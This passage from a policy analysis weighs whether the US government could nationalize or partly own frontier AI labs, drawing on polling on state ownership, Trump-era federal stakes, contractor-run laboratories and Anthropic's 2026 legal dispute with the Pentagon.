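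Culpepper's theory fits the ballot measures well but the fight over state laws less well. The industry's worst defeat came in the Senate in July 2025, when far fewer voters cared about AI, and happened mainly because state officials cared. The industry then blocked the safety bills in September 2026, during a very public argument about whether AI might kill everyone. The theory can explain this, since public attention leaves the political parties to decide a question, and the party in power sided with the companies. But on that explanation, public attention hurts the industry only when politicians who want to act on it have the votes.

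A bill to nationalize OpenAI would be front-page news for months, so companies could not rely on lobbying unopposed. They would have to win the argument in public, where their reputation is poor, though voters who dislike AI companies may not want the government to own them. The details of a smaller measure, such as the terms of a golden share or the definition of "developer" in a licensing law, would get much less attention, so the industry's lawyers could do a lot to shape them.

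### Influence over a president in an emergency

A president who wants to act alone is much harder to block than Congress. On the morning of 5 June 2026, Sacks, by then out of office, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Hours later Trump spoke in favour of public stakes, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Sacks was one of the best-connected investors in the country, but his public objection made no visible difference. Six months later, however, Trump had not taken a stake in any frontier lab.

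Political spending did not protect the labs from government pressure. In the same quarter that OpenAI and Anthropic set lobbying records, the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models and delayed OpenAI's. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies about recent security incidents. The companies may still have softened some of the government's measures. Trump abandoned a reportedly stronger order on AI a few weeks before he signed the voluntary one in June, and the September accord was also voluntary.

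None of this happened in an emergency as serious as the one Aschenbrenner imagined, and in such a crisis the industry's position would probably be worse. Voters would be paying close attention and might blame the companies, and rival labs would be tempted to offer their help in exchange for better treatment. A president could issue orders within hours, while lobbyists would need weeks to organize Congress against him, and Congress would then have to override his veto. The difficulty of passing a law, which protects the companies from the Sanders bill, would make it harder for them to stop the president.

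The evidence therefore supports a strong industry influence over ordinary legislation, especially the power to block it, but not a veto over emergency action. The president could order a lab to stop a training run, or put guards in a data centre, without a new law or the industry's consent if the courts accepted the president's authority. Buying a lab would still require Congress to appropriate money, and the companies have allies there.

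Companies would also have a say in how any order worked. The government would need their engineers, and former executives already sit on the task force that would advise the president. The companies would probably bargain over compensation, contracts and who stayed in charge. Industry lobbyists could help write the terms of a joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner had in mind.

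## American attitudes to state ownership

The cultural objection is that most Americans already think the government should not own businesses, which makes it easier for a company to fight a takeover. Americans have a long tradition of anti-statism, or distrust of a large or economically active central government, and a president who nationalized OpenAI would be defying it. Polls support the objection when pollsters ask a general question, but many more people approve when asked about a particular stake in particular companies. Since 2025, a Republican administration has acquired dozens of such stakes.

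### The liberal tradition

The political scientist Louis Hartz gave the classic version of the argument in *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955). He thought European socialism grew out of feudalism, because workers inherited a strong sense of class from a society of lords and peasants. The American colonists had left feudalism behind, so they had no aristocracy to overthrow and no reason to develop a socialist movement later. Nearly all of them came to share the ideas of the English philosopher John Locke, who held that people have natural rights to life, liberty and property, which governments exist to protect. Hartz thought Americans agreed on this so completely that they hardly noticed it was a belief, and that socialism therefore seemed foreign to them.

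In *American Exceptionalism* (1996), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset described an American creed of liberty, egalitarianism, individualism, populism and laissez-faire, the view that governments should leave business alone. In his account, being American means accepting these ideas, whereas Swedes remain Swedish whatever their politics. Even American trade unions were suspicious of the state. In the early twentieth century, their main federation opposed the compulsory unemployment insurance that European unions were demanding.

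If Hartz and Lipset were right, Americans regard state ownership of business as illegitimate, which is harder for a president to overcome than a belief that it is inefficient. A president can defend an unpopular policy by pointing to good results, but results would not persuade voters who thought the government had no right to own the company. Members of Congress would then be afraid to nationalize the labs even if they had the money, and if they did so anyway, their successors would be under pressure to sell them.

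The American public sector is small, which fits this argument. The Postal Service, the passenger railway Amtrak and the Tennessee Valley Authority together employ about 0.4 per cent of American workers. In France, where the government owns all of the main electricity company, EDF, state-owned companies employ around 3 per cent of workers. Norway's government owns about a third of the Oslo stock exchange by value, including two thirds of the oil company Equinor. Even after its recent acquisitions, the US government owns far less than 1 per cent of the American stock market.

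History fits the argument less well. Hartz's own earlier book was about Pennsylvania, which by 1844 owned shares in more than 150 companies, including banks and turnpikes. North Dakota and Nebraska are very conservative, yet North Dakota has owned a bank since 1919 and public bodies supply nearly all of Nebraska's electricity. When President Obama suggested in 2013 that the government might sell the Tennessee Valley Authority, Tennessee's Republican senators objected. People who dislike socialism may defend a public business that has provided a useful service for decades, without thinking of it as socialism.

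### Opposed in principle, in favour in practice

In *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), the public opinion researchers Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril used surveys from 1964 to compare Americans' views on principles and on programmes. On questions of principle, such as whether the government had gone too far in regulating business, 50 per cent of Americans were conservative and 16 per cent liberal. On programmes such as federal aid to schools, medical care for the elderly and public housing, 65 per cent were liberal and 14 per cent conservative. Almost a quarter of the public was conservative about principles and liberal about programmes.

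This matters for AI because polls could accurately find both that a large majority opposes government ownership of companies in principle and that a large majority supports a specific programme to give the public half the stock of AI companies. The outcome of a real political fight would then depend partly on whether voters thought they were deciding on the principle or the programme.

Free and Cantril asked about programmes that paid for schools, housing and medical care, not about the government taking over a company, so the comparison has limits. A fund that sends every household a yearly dividend, as Senator Sanders wants, is fairly similar to Social Security. A government laboratory doing secret military research would offer voters no such visible benefit, so Free and Cantril's finding is a better reason to expect support for the Sanders bill than for Aschenbrenner's project.

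### Capitalism, socialism and big business

Americans still prefer capitalism to socialism, but their opinion of capitalism has fallen. The table, from Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.*, gives the share with a positive view of each in August 2025.

| | Capitalism | Socialism | Big business |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 54% | 39% | 37% |
| Democrats | 42% | 66% | 17% |
| Independents | 51% | 38% | 36% |
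| Republicans | 74% | 14% | 60% |

The 54 per cent figure for capitalism is the lowest since Gallup first asked in 2010. Free enterprise scored 81 per cent, so some of the people who dislike capitalism must be thinking of large corporations. Big business's reputation has fallen steeply since 2019, when 52 per cent of Americans had a positive view of it.

More recent polls are similar. In an August 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,287 adults, two-thirds thought the free market was good for the economy, but 60 per cent called the economic system unfair and half wanted the government to do "a lot" to make it fairer, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Most Americans think the economic system is rigged* (2026). Among Democrats, 58 per cent had a positive view of socialism, compared with 32 per cent for capitalism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Socialism in practice means more power for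 the Trump administration, experts say* (2026).

These answers are poor evidence of attitudes to nationalization, because people disagree about what socialism is. In a separate survey of 1,100 adult citizens that month, YouGov (2026) found 31 per cent favourable to socialism and 43 per cent unfavourable. When the company asked which of 24 things were examples of socialism, 65 per cent chose free healthcare for all, the most common answer, and 47 per cent of Democrats chose public libraries. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, reports in *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* that only 18 per cent of voters in a September survey defined socialism as government control of the economy and the means of production. The gap that Free and Cantril noticed also persists. In the *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll*, 78 per cent of voters favoured free enterprise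 over socialism, but 69 per cent supported Medicare for All, under which the government would replace most private health insurance.

Distrust of government remains strong. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 81 per cent of registered voters agreed with Reagan's statement that "government is the problem", according to Fox Business' *Americans optimistic about innovation addressing major challenges, survey finds*. But voters now distrust technology companies at least as much. In 2019, 58 per cent thought big government was the greater threat to the country's future, and 35 per cent thought Big Tech was. This year 52 per cent chose Big Tech and 47 per cent big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Lipset's creed included populism as well as laissez-faire, and a politician could appeal to Americans' suspicion of powerful elites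 to justify nationalizing a lab.

### How the question changes the answer

Support for public ownership of shares in companies has ranged from 19 to 69 per cent in recent polls. The lowest figure, for federal part-ownership of American companies in general, comes from a CNBC survey of July 2026 quoted in the newsletter Opinion Today (2026). The highest, for a transfer of AI companies' stock, comes from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) and The Washington Times (2025) each reported another poll from the week in August 2025 when the government announced its Intel stake.

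| Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result | Support by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025, 600 people, weighted to resemble midterm voters (The Washington Times) | Stakes in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support | 62% in favour | Republicans 83%, independents 52%, Democrats 49% |
| 25–26 August 2025, 1,000 registered voters (Napolitan News Service) | A significant federal stake in a private company | 23% appropriate, 56% disapprove | Not given |
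| Same survey | The Intel stake | 43% in favour, 38% opposed | Not given |
| 18–29 June 2026, about half of 1,690 adults (Verasight) | A law making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund | 69% in favour | Democrats 82%, independents 77%, Republicans 59% |
| Same dates, the other half | The same law, described as Bernie Sanders's proposal | 64% in favour | Republicans 48% |
| July 2026 (Opinion Today, quoting CNBC) | Federal part-ownership of US companies | 19% appropriate, 49% not, 32% undecided | Not given |

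The Napolitan News Service survey is the most useful test of Free and Cantril's distinction, because the same people answered both questions. Only 23 per cent thought significant government stakes were appropriate, but 43 per cent favoured the one in Intel. At least a fifth of voters therefore supported the Intel stake without endorsing the principle. Some of them may have been Republicans following Trump. They may also have seen the stake as a temporary exception, since voters favoured selling the stock as quickly as possible by 43 per cent to 32.

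The 62 per cent in favour of national security stakes probably overstates support. The question mentioned both security and taxpayers' money, two of the best arguments for a stake. Independents divided 52 to 48, so the pollster apparently didn't offer an undecided option. In the CNBC survey almost a third of people were undecided, and the share in favour could have been well above 19 per cent if they had been pushed to choose.

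The Verasight poll is the most direct evidence on AI. Its question was about making companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and didn't mention the government, the board seats or the possible effect on people's retirement savings. Support was five points lower when the question named Sanders, but that difference could be chance, because each version went to about half the sample and the margin of error for a half is around four points. The share who "strongly" supported the plan was three points higher in the version that named him, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*.

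Party loyalty explains some of these results better than anti-statism does. Republicans were much keener than Democrats on government stakes in the week that Trump acquired one, but much less keen than Democrats on a stake that a socialist had proposed. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough. But 83 per cent of Republicans supported some government ownership in August 2025, so most of them did not object to all of it on principle.

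Americans are even more willing to let the government control AI companies without owning them. In the same June survey, 81 per cent said the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, including 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans. Forty-nine per cent said the government should have the final say in a dispute over safety, while 15 per cent said the companies should. But trust in the government is limited. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, only 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent Anthropic.

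Having the government run an AI company may be less popular than having it own part of one. In a September 2026 poll published by the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, large majorities of Democratic voters supported public "ownership and operation" of healthcare and the electricity grid, and a slight majority supported it for railways. For AI, the think tank's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) says only that far more Democrats supported it than opposed it, which suggests that supporters fell short of a majority. In June, 82 per cent of Democrats had supported the stock transfer.

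Younger voters may be more open to a full takeover. In August 2025 Rasmussen Reports (2025) surveyed 1,201 likely voters aged 18 to 39 and found that three-quarters favoured nationalizing major industries. It ran the survey with StoppingSocialism.com, a campaign site that had reason to want an alarming result.

These people had mostly not heard anyone attack the proposals they were asked about. Voters in Maine had heard both sides by November 2023, when they voted on a ballot measure for a new public company to buy out the state's two large electricity utilities. The bigger utility, Central Maine Power, was notorious for poor customer service. But the utilities' owners spent more than twenty times as much as the measure's supporters, warned that the purchase would put billions of dollars of debt on customers' bills, and won with about 70 per cent of the vote. AI companies could afford a much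 larger campaign. A stock tax would be less vulnerable to the argument about debt, since the government would not have to borrow to pay for the shares, but the companies could tell voters that it would take money from their pensions.

### Federal stakes under Trump

The strongest evidence against the cultural objection is how many companies the federal government now partly owns. The table lists some of the earlier deals.

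| Company | Business | Date | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Steel | June 2025 | Golden share |
| MP Materials | Rare earth metals and magnets | July 2025 | Right to about 15% |
| Intel | Computer chips | August 2025 | 9.9% |
| Lithium Americas | Lithium mining | Autumn 2025 | 5% of the company and 5% of its Nevada mine |
| Trilogy Metals | Mineral exploration in Alaska | Autumn 2025 | 10% |
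| Vulcan Elements | Magnets | November 2025 | $50 million of shares |

In June 2026, the Cato Institute's Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) wrote in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that the government had stakes in more than 20 companies. The R Street Institute counted a dozen at around the same time, perhaps because it left out unfinished deals. By late October the total was about 40, so it may have nearly doubled in the four months before an election, and Republican voters did not rebel. Some conservatives objected to the Intel deal as a step towards socialism, but Trump called opponents of the idea "stupid people", according to The Washington Times.

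None of these deals is close to nationalizing a frontier lab. Most involve a small share of a company that makes something the Pentagon needs, and many of the companies wanted the money. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said after the Intel deal that the government did not plan to interfere in how the companies operated. U.S. Steel is the exception, because the government holds a golden share in it.

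Some Democrats want to use the same powers as Trump, though they could have used the stakes to attack him as a socialist. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported in October that progressives were already considering how to use stakes in private companies for their own goals, with the 2028 presidential election in mind. If a Democrat wins, the new administration could inherit shares in dozens of companies and would have to decide whether to sell them. Huddleston and DeHaven had warned in June that once the government starts acquiring stakes, the parties can only fight over who uses the power and for what.

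### Opposition from the right

The most prominent Republican critic was David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. He attacked the Sanders plan in June but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. He blamed the heads of AI companies for frightening people about job losses, and joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

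Sacks's serious objection to a "corporate-government fusion" was that it would give the government power over information. Many conservatives fear a central bank digital currency because officials could monitor what people buy, and Sacks thought a government AI would be worse. People increasingly ask AI systems what is true, so a government that ran them could hide facts or favour its own opinions. It could also monitor what people asked and limit services to those who behaved as it wanted, as in a Chinese-style social credit system.

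Huddleston and DeHaven raised a similar point about privacy, asking whether owning shares might give the government access to users' conversations that it could not otherwise get. They also thought the government would choose its companies too early. In the 1990s some journalists thought Yahoo had won the search engine contest, and a decade later others wondered whether anyone would ever displace the social network MySpace. A government that had bought shares in either company would have had a reason to protect it from the competitors that replaced it.

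The R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and the "soft" kind, which includes minority stakes and profit-sharing. It argues that officials protect the companies they are responsible for. Its main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and prices for four decades. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the board, concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that Congress should abolish it. On censorship, the institute cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran.

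These examples are better arguments against government control than against government ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board never owned an airline, and Carr threatened broadcasters that the government did not own. An agency that had to approve every AI model could put similar pressure on a lab. Public ownership would add the power to appoint directors and perhaps to see users' data, but anyone who accepts the argument about censorship should also worry about a strict licensing system. The R Street Institute does, and it objects to licensing and review procedures for AI. The public does not seem to share that worry, since 81 per cent want the government to be able to block dangerous models.

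*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026), from the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that a government that shares in a business's profits "inevitably" ends up directing it. The US government's own deals do not support so strong a claim. It holds a large stake in Intel but has agreed to be passive, and it gives orders at U.S. Steel through a share that entitles it to no profit. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and mostly leaves the companies to their managers. The argument is more persuasive about AI labs, because the government would also be their regulator and an important customer, so an official who wanted a favour could apply pressure in several ways at once.

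### Support and doubts on the left

In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a takeover was a matter of survival (Ackerman, 2026). He called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs could not be trusted with. He attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which in his reading would let a model kill or seriously injure up to 50 people before regulators stepped in. He also quoted an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman argued that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building something that could end humanity or exaggerating to raise their share prices.

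Ackerman opposes the national security state that Aschenbrenner wants to strengthen, yet both compare AI to weapons of mass destruction and conclude that private companies should not control it. Anti-statism is a weak answer to this argument, because few Americans think private citizens have a right to own nuclear bombs. But the danger and secrecy that Ackerman describes are also reasons to let the government inspect labs and stop training runs, which would leave the companies in private hands. To justify state ownership, he needs to show that a private lab would evade such controls or weaken them by lobbying.

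People's Policy Project makes the more practical argument that public ownership can win elections if candidates present it as a way to lower the cost of living. Its example is Zohran Mamdani, who promised city-owned grocery stores and became mayor of New York. But in its own poll, grocery stores were among the industries that Democrats least wanted the government to own. Mamdani's victory therefore suggests that a candidate can win despite an unpopular proposal for public ownership, at least in New York, but it is weaker evidence that such proposals win votes. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) also links nationalization to the cost of living. That link is easier to argue for electricity than for AI, since most people pay for electricity and many use AI for free.

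Some people on the left object to public stakes for reasons other than distrust of the state. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who want the government to take over the labs if investors abandon them, did not oppose Senator Bernie Sanders's plan outright. But in June, Sanders and Schneier (2026) warned in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that shares would tie the public interest to the companies' profits, and that the government would then want to remove regulations that hold the companies back. On this view, a small public stake could be worse than none, because it gives the government a reason to protect the company without the power to change how it behaves.

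### Forms of ownership that voters might accept

Trump acquired stakes in 40 companies while keeping his voters' support, so Americans' distrust of state ownership does not rule it out. On AI, Americans appear to prefer government control to government ownership, provided that the purpose is safety. They may be less happy with officials running a company day to day, though the evidence for that comes mainly from one poll of Democrats.

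The distrust seems mainly to affect how politicians describe ownership. Trump calls his idea a "partnership", and Senator Sanders, a self-described socialist, calls his a sovereign wealth fund. They have good reason to choose such words, since YouGov found that 27 per cent of Americans would ever vote for a candidate who identified as a socialist and 45 per cent would not. Hartz saw something similar in the 1930s, when he thought Franklin Roosevelt departed a long way from Locke's principles but avoided challenging them openly by presenting his reforms as practical experiments.

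How the government describes a stake or takeover also limits what it can do afterwards. An administration that has promised to be a passive investor will face criticism if it starts choosing a lab's research projects. One that calls a takeover a temporary rescue will face pressure to sell, as many voters wanted it to do with Intel. These promises are easy to break in an emergency, but they help explain why American stakes have been small and mostly come without board seats.

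The cultural objection is therefore strongest against a permanent lab that the government openly owns and manages. It is weak against a public fund that pays dividends, and against safety controls on private companies. Many voters would probably accept Aschenbrenner's joint venture between the government and private shareholders if the president presented it as national defence. None of these pollsters asked about a lab that the government bought outright and ran in secret. Voters would get no dividend from such a lab and little information about what their money was paying for.

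## Why both parties prefer contracts and partnership

The last of the four objections is that Republicans and Democrats both prefer hiring AI labs to buying them, and that contracts and orders get them what they want. Private companies have done most of the work on the United States' secret weapons for more than eighty years, so a president who wanted a secret AI project could hire a lab to build it. The preference has a long history, but it is less certain that contracts and orders are enough. The best test came in 2026, when Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon.

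### From public arsenals to private contractors

*What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026) points out that the government researched, developed and made most of its own weapons before the Second World War. The Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, for example, had made the army's muskets and rifles since the 1790s. By the time the government closed it in 1968, companies made most American weapons.

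*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, attributes this change to anti-statism, Americans' suspicion of central power. A long military rivalry usually makes a government more powerful, because it has to raise taxes, draft soldiers and direct industry. Friedberg argued that the Soviet threat pushed the United States in this direction, but that anti-statism held it back. In its account of the book, the Claremont Review of Books says the country might otherwise have had measures including central planning, heavier taxes and weapons made in public factories.

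The arsenals had powerful opponents in manufacturers, who wanted the work, and their allies in Congress, who considered public factories unfair competition. The Air Force had few factories of its own and bought from industry, while the Army still liked to develop weapons in-house. In the mid-1950s the two services built missiles of similar range. The Army designed its Jupiter at the Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, and the Air Force hired the Douglas company to build its Thor. The Pentagon put the Air Force in charge of operating both missiles, and the Army's rocket designers soon moved to NASA.

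Both parties helped shift the government from making goods to buying them. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower's budget office told agencies not to make things they could buy from private business. Lyndon Johnson's administration restated the policy in 1966, and his defence secretary closed the Springfield Armory.

Anti-statism was probably not the only cause. Companies could pay engineers more than the arsenals could, and members of Congress liked having defence factories in their districts. But all of these reasons also apply to AI, and the government is starting from a weaker position than in 1945, when it already owned the arsenals it went on to give up. It would have to acquire a frontier lab, since it owns none now.

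Friedberg's history is weaker evidence against government control than against government ownership, because anti-statism affected who owned the factories much more than who decided what they made. The Pentagon specified its contractors' products in great detail, audited their costs and decided which foreign countries could buy from them.

In her 2014 book *America Inc.?*, the political scientist Linda Weiss described a web of agencies and companies that she called "governed interdependence", according to Alex Roland's review. Agencies concerned with national security paid for research, helped companies develop new skills, bought the results and set up investment funds. IBM learned much of what it knew about computers from an air defence project, and a fund supported mainly by the CIA backed the software behind Google Earth. Dostal (2014), in *America Inc?*, reports that Weiss considered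 the United States a "hybrid state" rather than a free-market economy.

If Weiss is right, distrust of the state leads American officials to intervene through private companies, but not necessarily to intervene less. Her argument is presumably consistent with a government that tests a lab's models, rents its computers and vets its staff while shareholders still own the company. But the idea of a hybrid is difficult to test because it covers almost anything short of a state monopoly, including an ordinary research contract and the government's shares in Intel.

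### How contractor-operated laboratories work

The best-established hybrid is the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. The Department of Energy owns seventeen national laboratories, and outside organizations run sixteen of them. The operator employs the scientists. The department repays the operator's approved costs and usually adds a fee that depends partly on performance. Federal officials at the site check safety, security and spending.

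The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security and management failures, the Department of Energy invited other bidders, and a group that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. That group lost the contract in 2018. The government thus replaced the laboratory's management twice, and most of the scientists stayed both times.

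Washington could use the same arrangement for AI. It could build a secure data centre, own the chips and the models trained on them, and pay OpenAI or Anthropic to do the training. It would still have to pay for the chips, but it would not have to spend more than $1 trillion to buy the labs.

Replacing the operator would be harder than at Los Alamos, though. Weapons scientists in New Mexico have few other employers to choose from, so they usually transfer to the new contractor. AI researchers could return to the company that had lent them or go to one of its competitors. The government would keep the chips, which lose value quickly, and a model that fewer and fewer people knew how to improve.

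### What the government gains by buying

Pay is one reason to leave researchers in private companies. Most federal civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay their best researchers millions, largely in shares. A contractor can pay market salaries and charge the government for them, and Congress doesn't have to change the civil service rules.

Contracts also spread the cost of development. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, slightly more than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon could get a frontier model for so little because other customers were paying for most of the research. But the low price meant that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract.

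Buying an existing model is quicker than starting a laboratory, although secret work still takes time to arrange. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top secret projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Officials may also hope that a contractor will take the blame when something goes wrong, but this often doesn't happen. When the government's health insurance website failed in 2013, officials and contractors blamed each other in front of Congress, while voters mostly blamed President Obama. A contract probably protects officials better from criticism over small failures than over a highly public disaster.

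In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield thought nationalization very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges, and the government's lack of capacity and experience. He argued that officials would want companies' "active and willing partnership" because willing companies would contribute expertise and money and be less likely to sue. To keep them willing, the government would have to let them profit from the AI they built.

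Belfield took the F-35 fighter as his model, which Lockheed Martin developed for the United States with contributions from allied countries. He admitted that the programme was notorious for delays and cost overruns. He also considered a national AI project more secure than one run by private companies or an alliance. An administration whose main concern was espionage could accept most of his argument and still want a state laboratory.

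### The same choice under Biden and Trump

The two most recent presidents have disagreed about AI regulation, but both have relied on private labs for the most advanced models. The table shows four examples.

| Date | President | Arrangement | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden | National security memorandum on AI | Submit models for voluntary testing, and sell more AI to defence and intelligence agencies |
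| July 2025 | Trump | Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI adapt their models for military use |
| November 2025 | Trump | Genesis Mission | Work with the national laboratories on AI for scientific research |
| September 2026 | Trump | White House Accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December |

Biden's memorandum told the government's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before their release, but only if the companies cooperated. Trump's order compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The government already owned the laboratories and supercomputers at the centre of the plan, but it still turned to companies for frontier models. By the end of 2025, the Department of Energy had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

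These examples show what officials choose when companies are willing to help, but they are weaker evidence of what officials would do if a company refused. Trump has also acquired shares in dozens of other companies despite his preference for contracts.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

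In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans through surveillance. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

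Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

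The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. Belfield had noted that it was designed to set priorities and was not a very intrusive way to direct a company. It would have been a poor fit for this dispute, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude and objected only to the terms. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

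Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. Anthropic sells much of its AI through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all defence contractors, so a complete ban would have hurt far more than losing the Pentagon contract. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in military contracts and that it would sue. In early March it published a calmer statement in which Amodei accepted that operational decisions belonged to the military and apologized for a leaked internal post.

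Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, so the company had to challenge the label in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled provisionally for Anthropic on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 27 August she decided most of the case in its favour, holding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first.

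Much of the Pentagon's case had failed by then. It had first argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military installed it, but the evidence showed that the company could not. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

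A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to reconsider, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

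The government's best argument was its lawyers' claim that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If that's right, the Pentagon has to trust the company that makes them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier claims control over lawful uses.

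Anthropic's lawyers responded at an earlier hearing that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could stop buying it without declaring the company a security risk, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the range of behaviour that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

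The dispute gives mixed support to the claim that the government can get what it wants by contract. The Pentagon never got Claude on its own terms, but it did get other models. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work the day after the administration acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hegseth had told Amodei, correctly, that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. His position would have been much weaker if Claude had been a year ahead of every competitor.

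Even though it had alternatives, the government was reluctant to lose Anthropic. Lin found that the Pentagon kept negotiating immediately after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work.

### Export controls and licensing in practice

The second dispute was about the public release of Anthropic's models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the administration began work on the order for voluntary reviews. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

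Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, its version for the general public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

Dean Ball writes in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that the administration acted because of security fears. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help a hostile country, so there was a serious case for keeping it from foreign users. The AI news publication Transformer notes in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Transformer called the administration's action arbitrary and suspected that officials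 were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". The same article says that allied governments lost access to Mythos too. The Pentagon had argued that no supplier should be able to cut off a model the United States relied on, but Washington then made Anthropic cut off America's allies.

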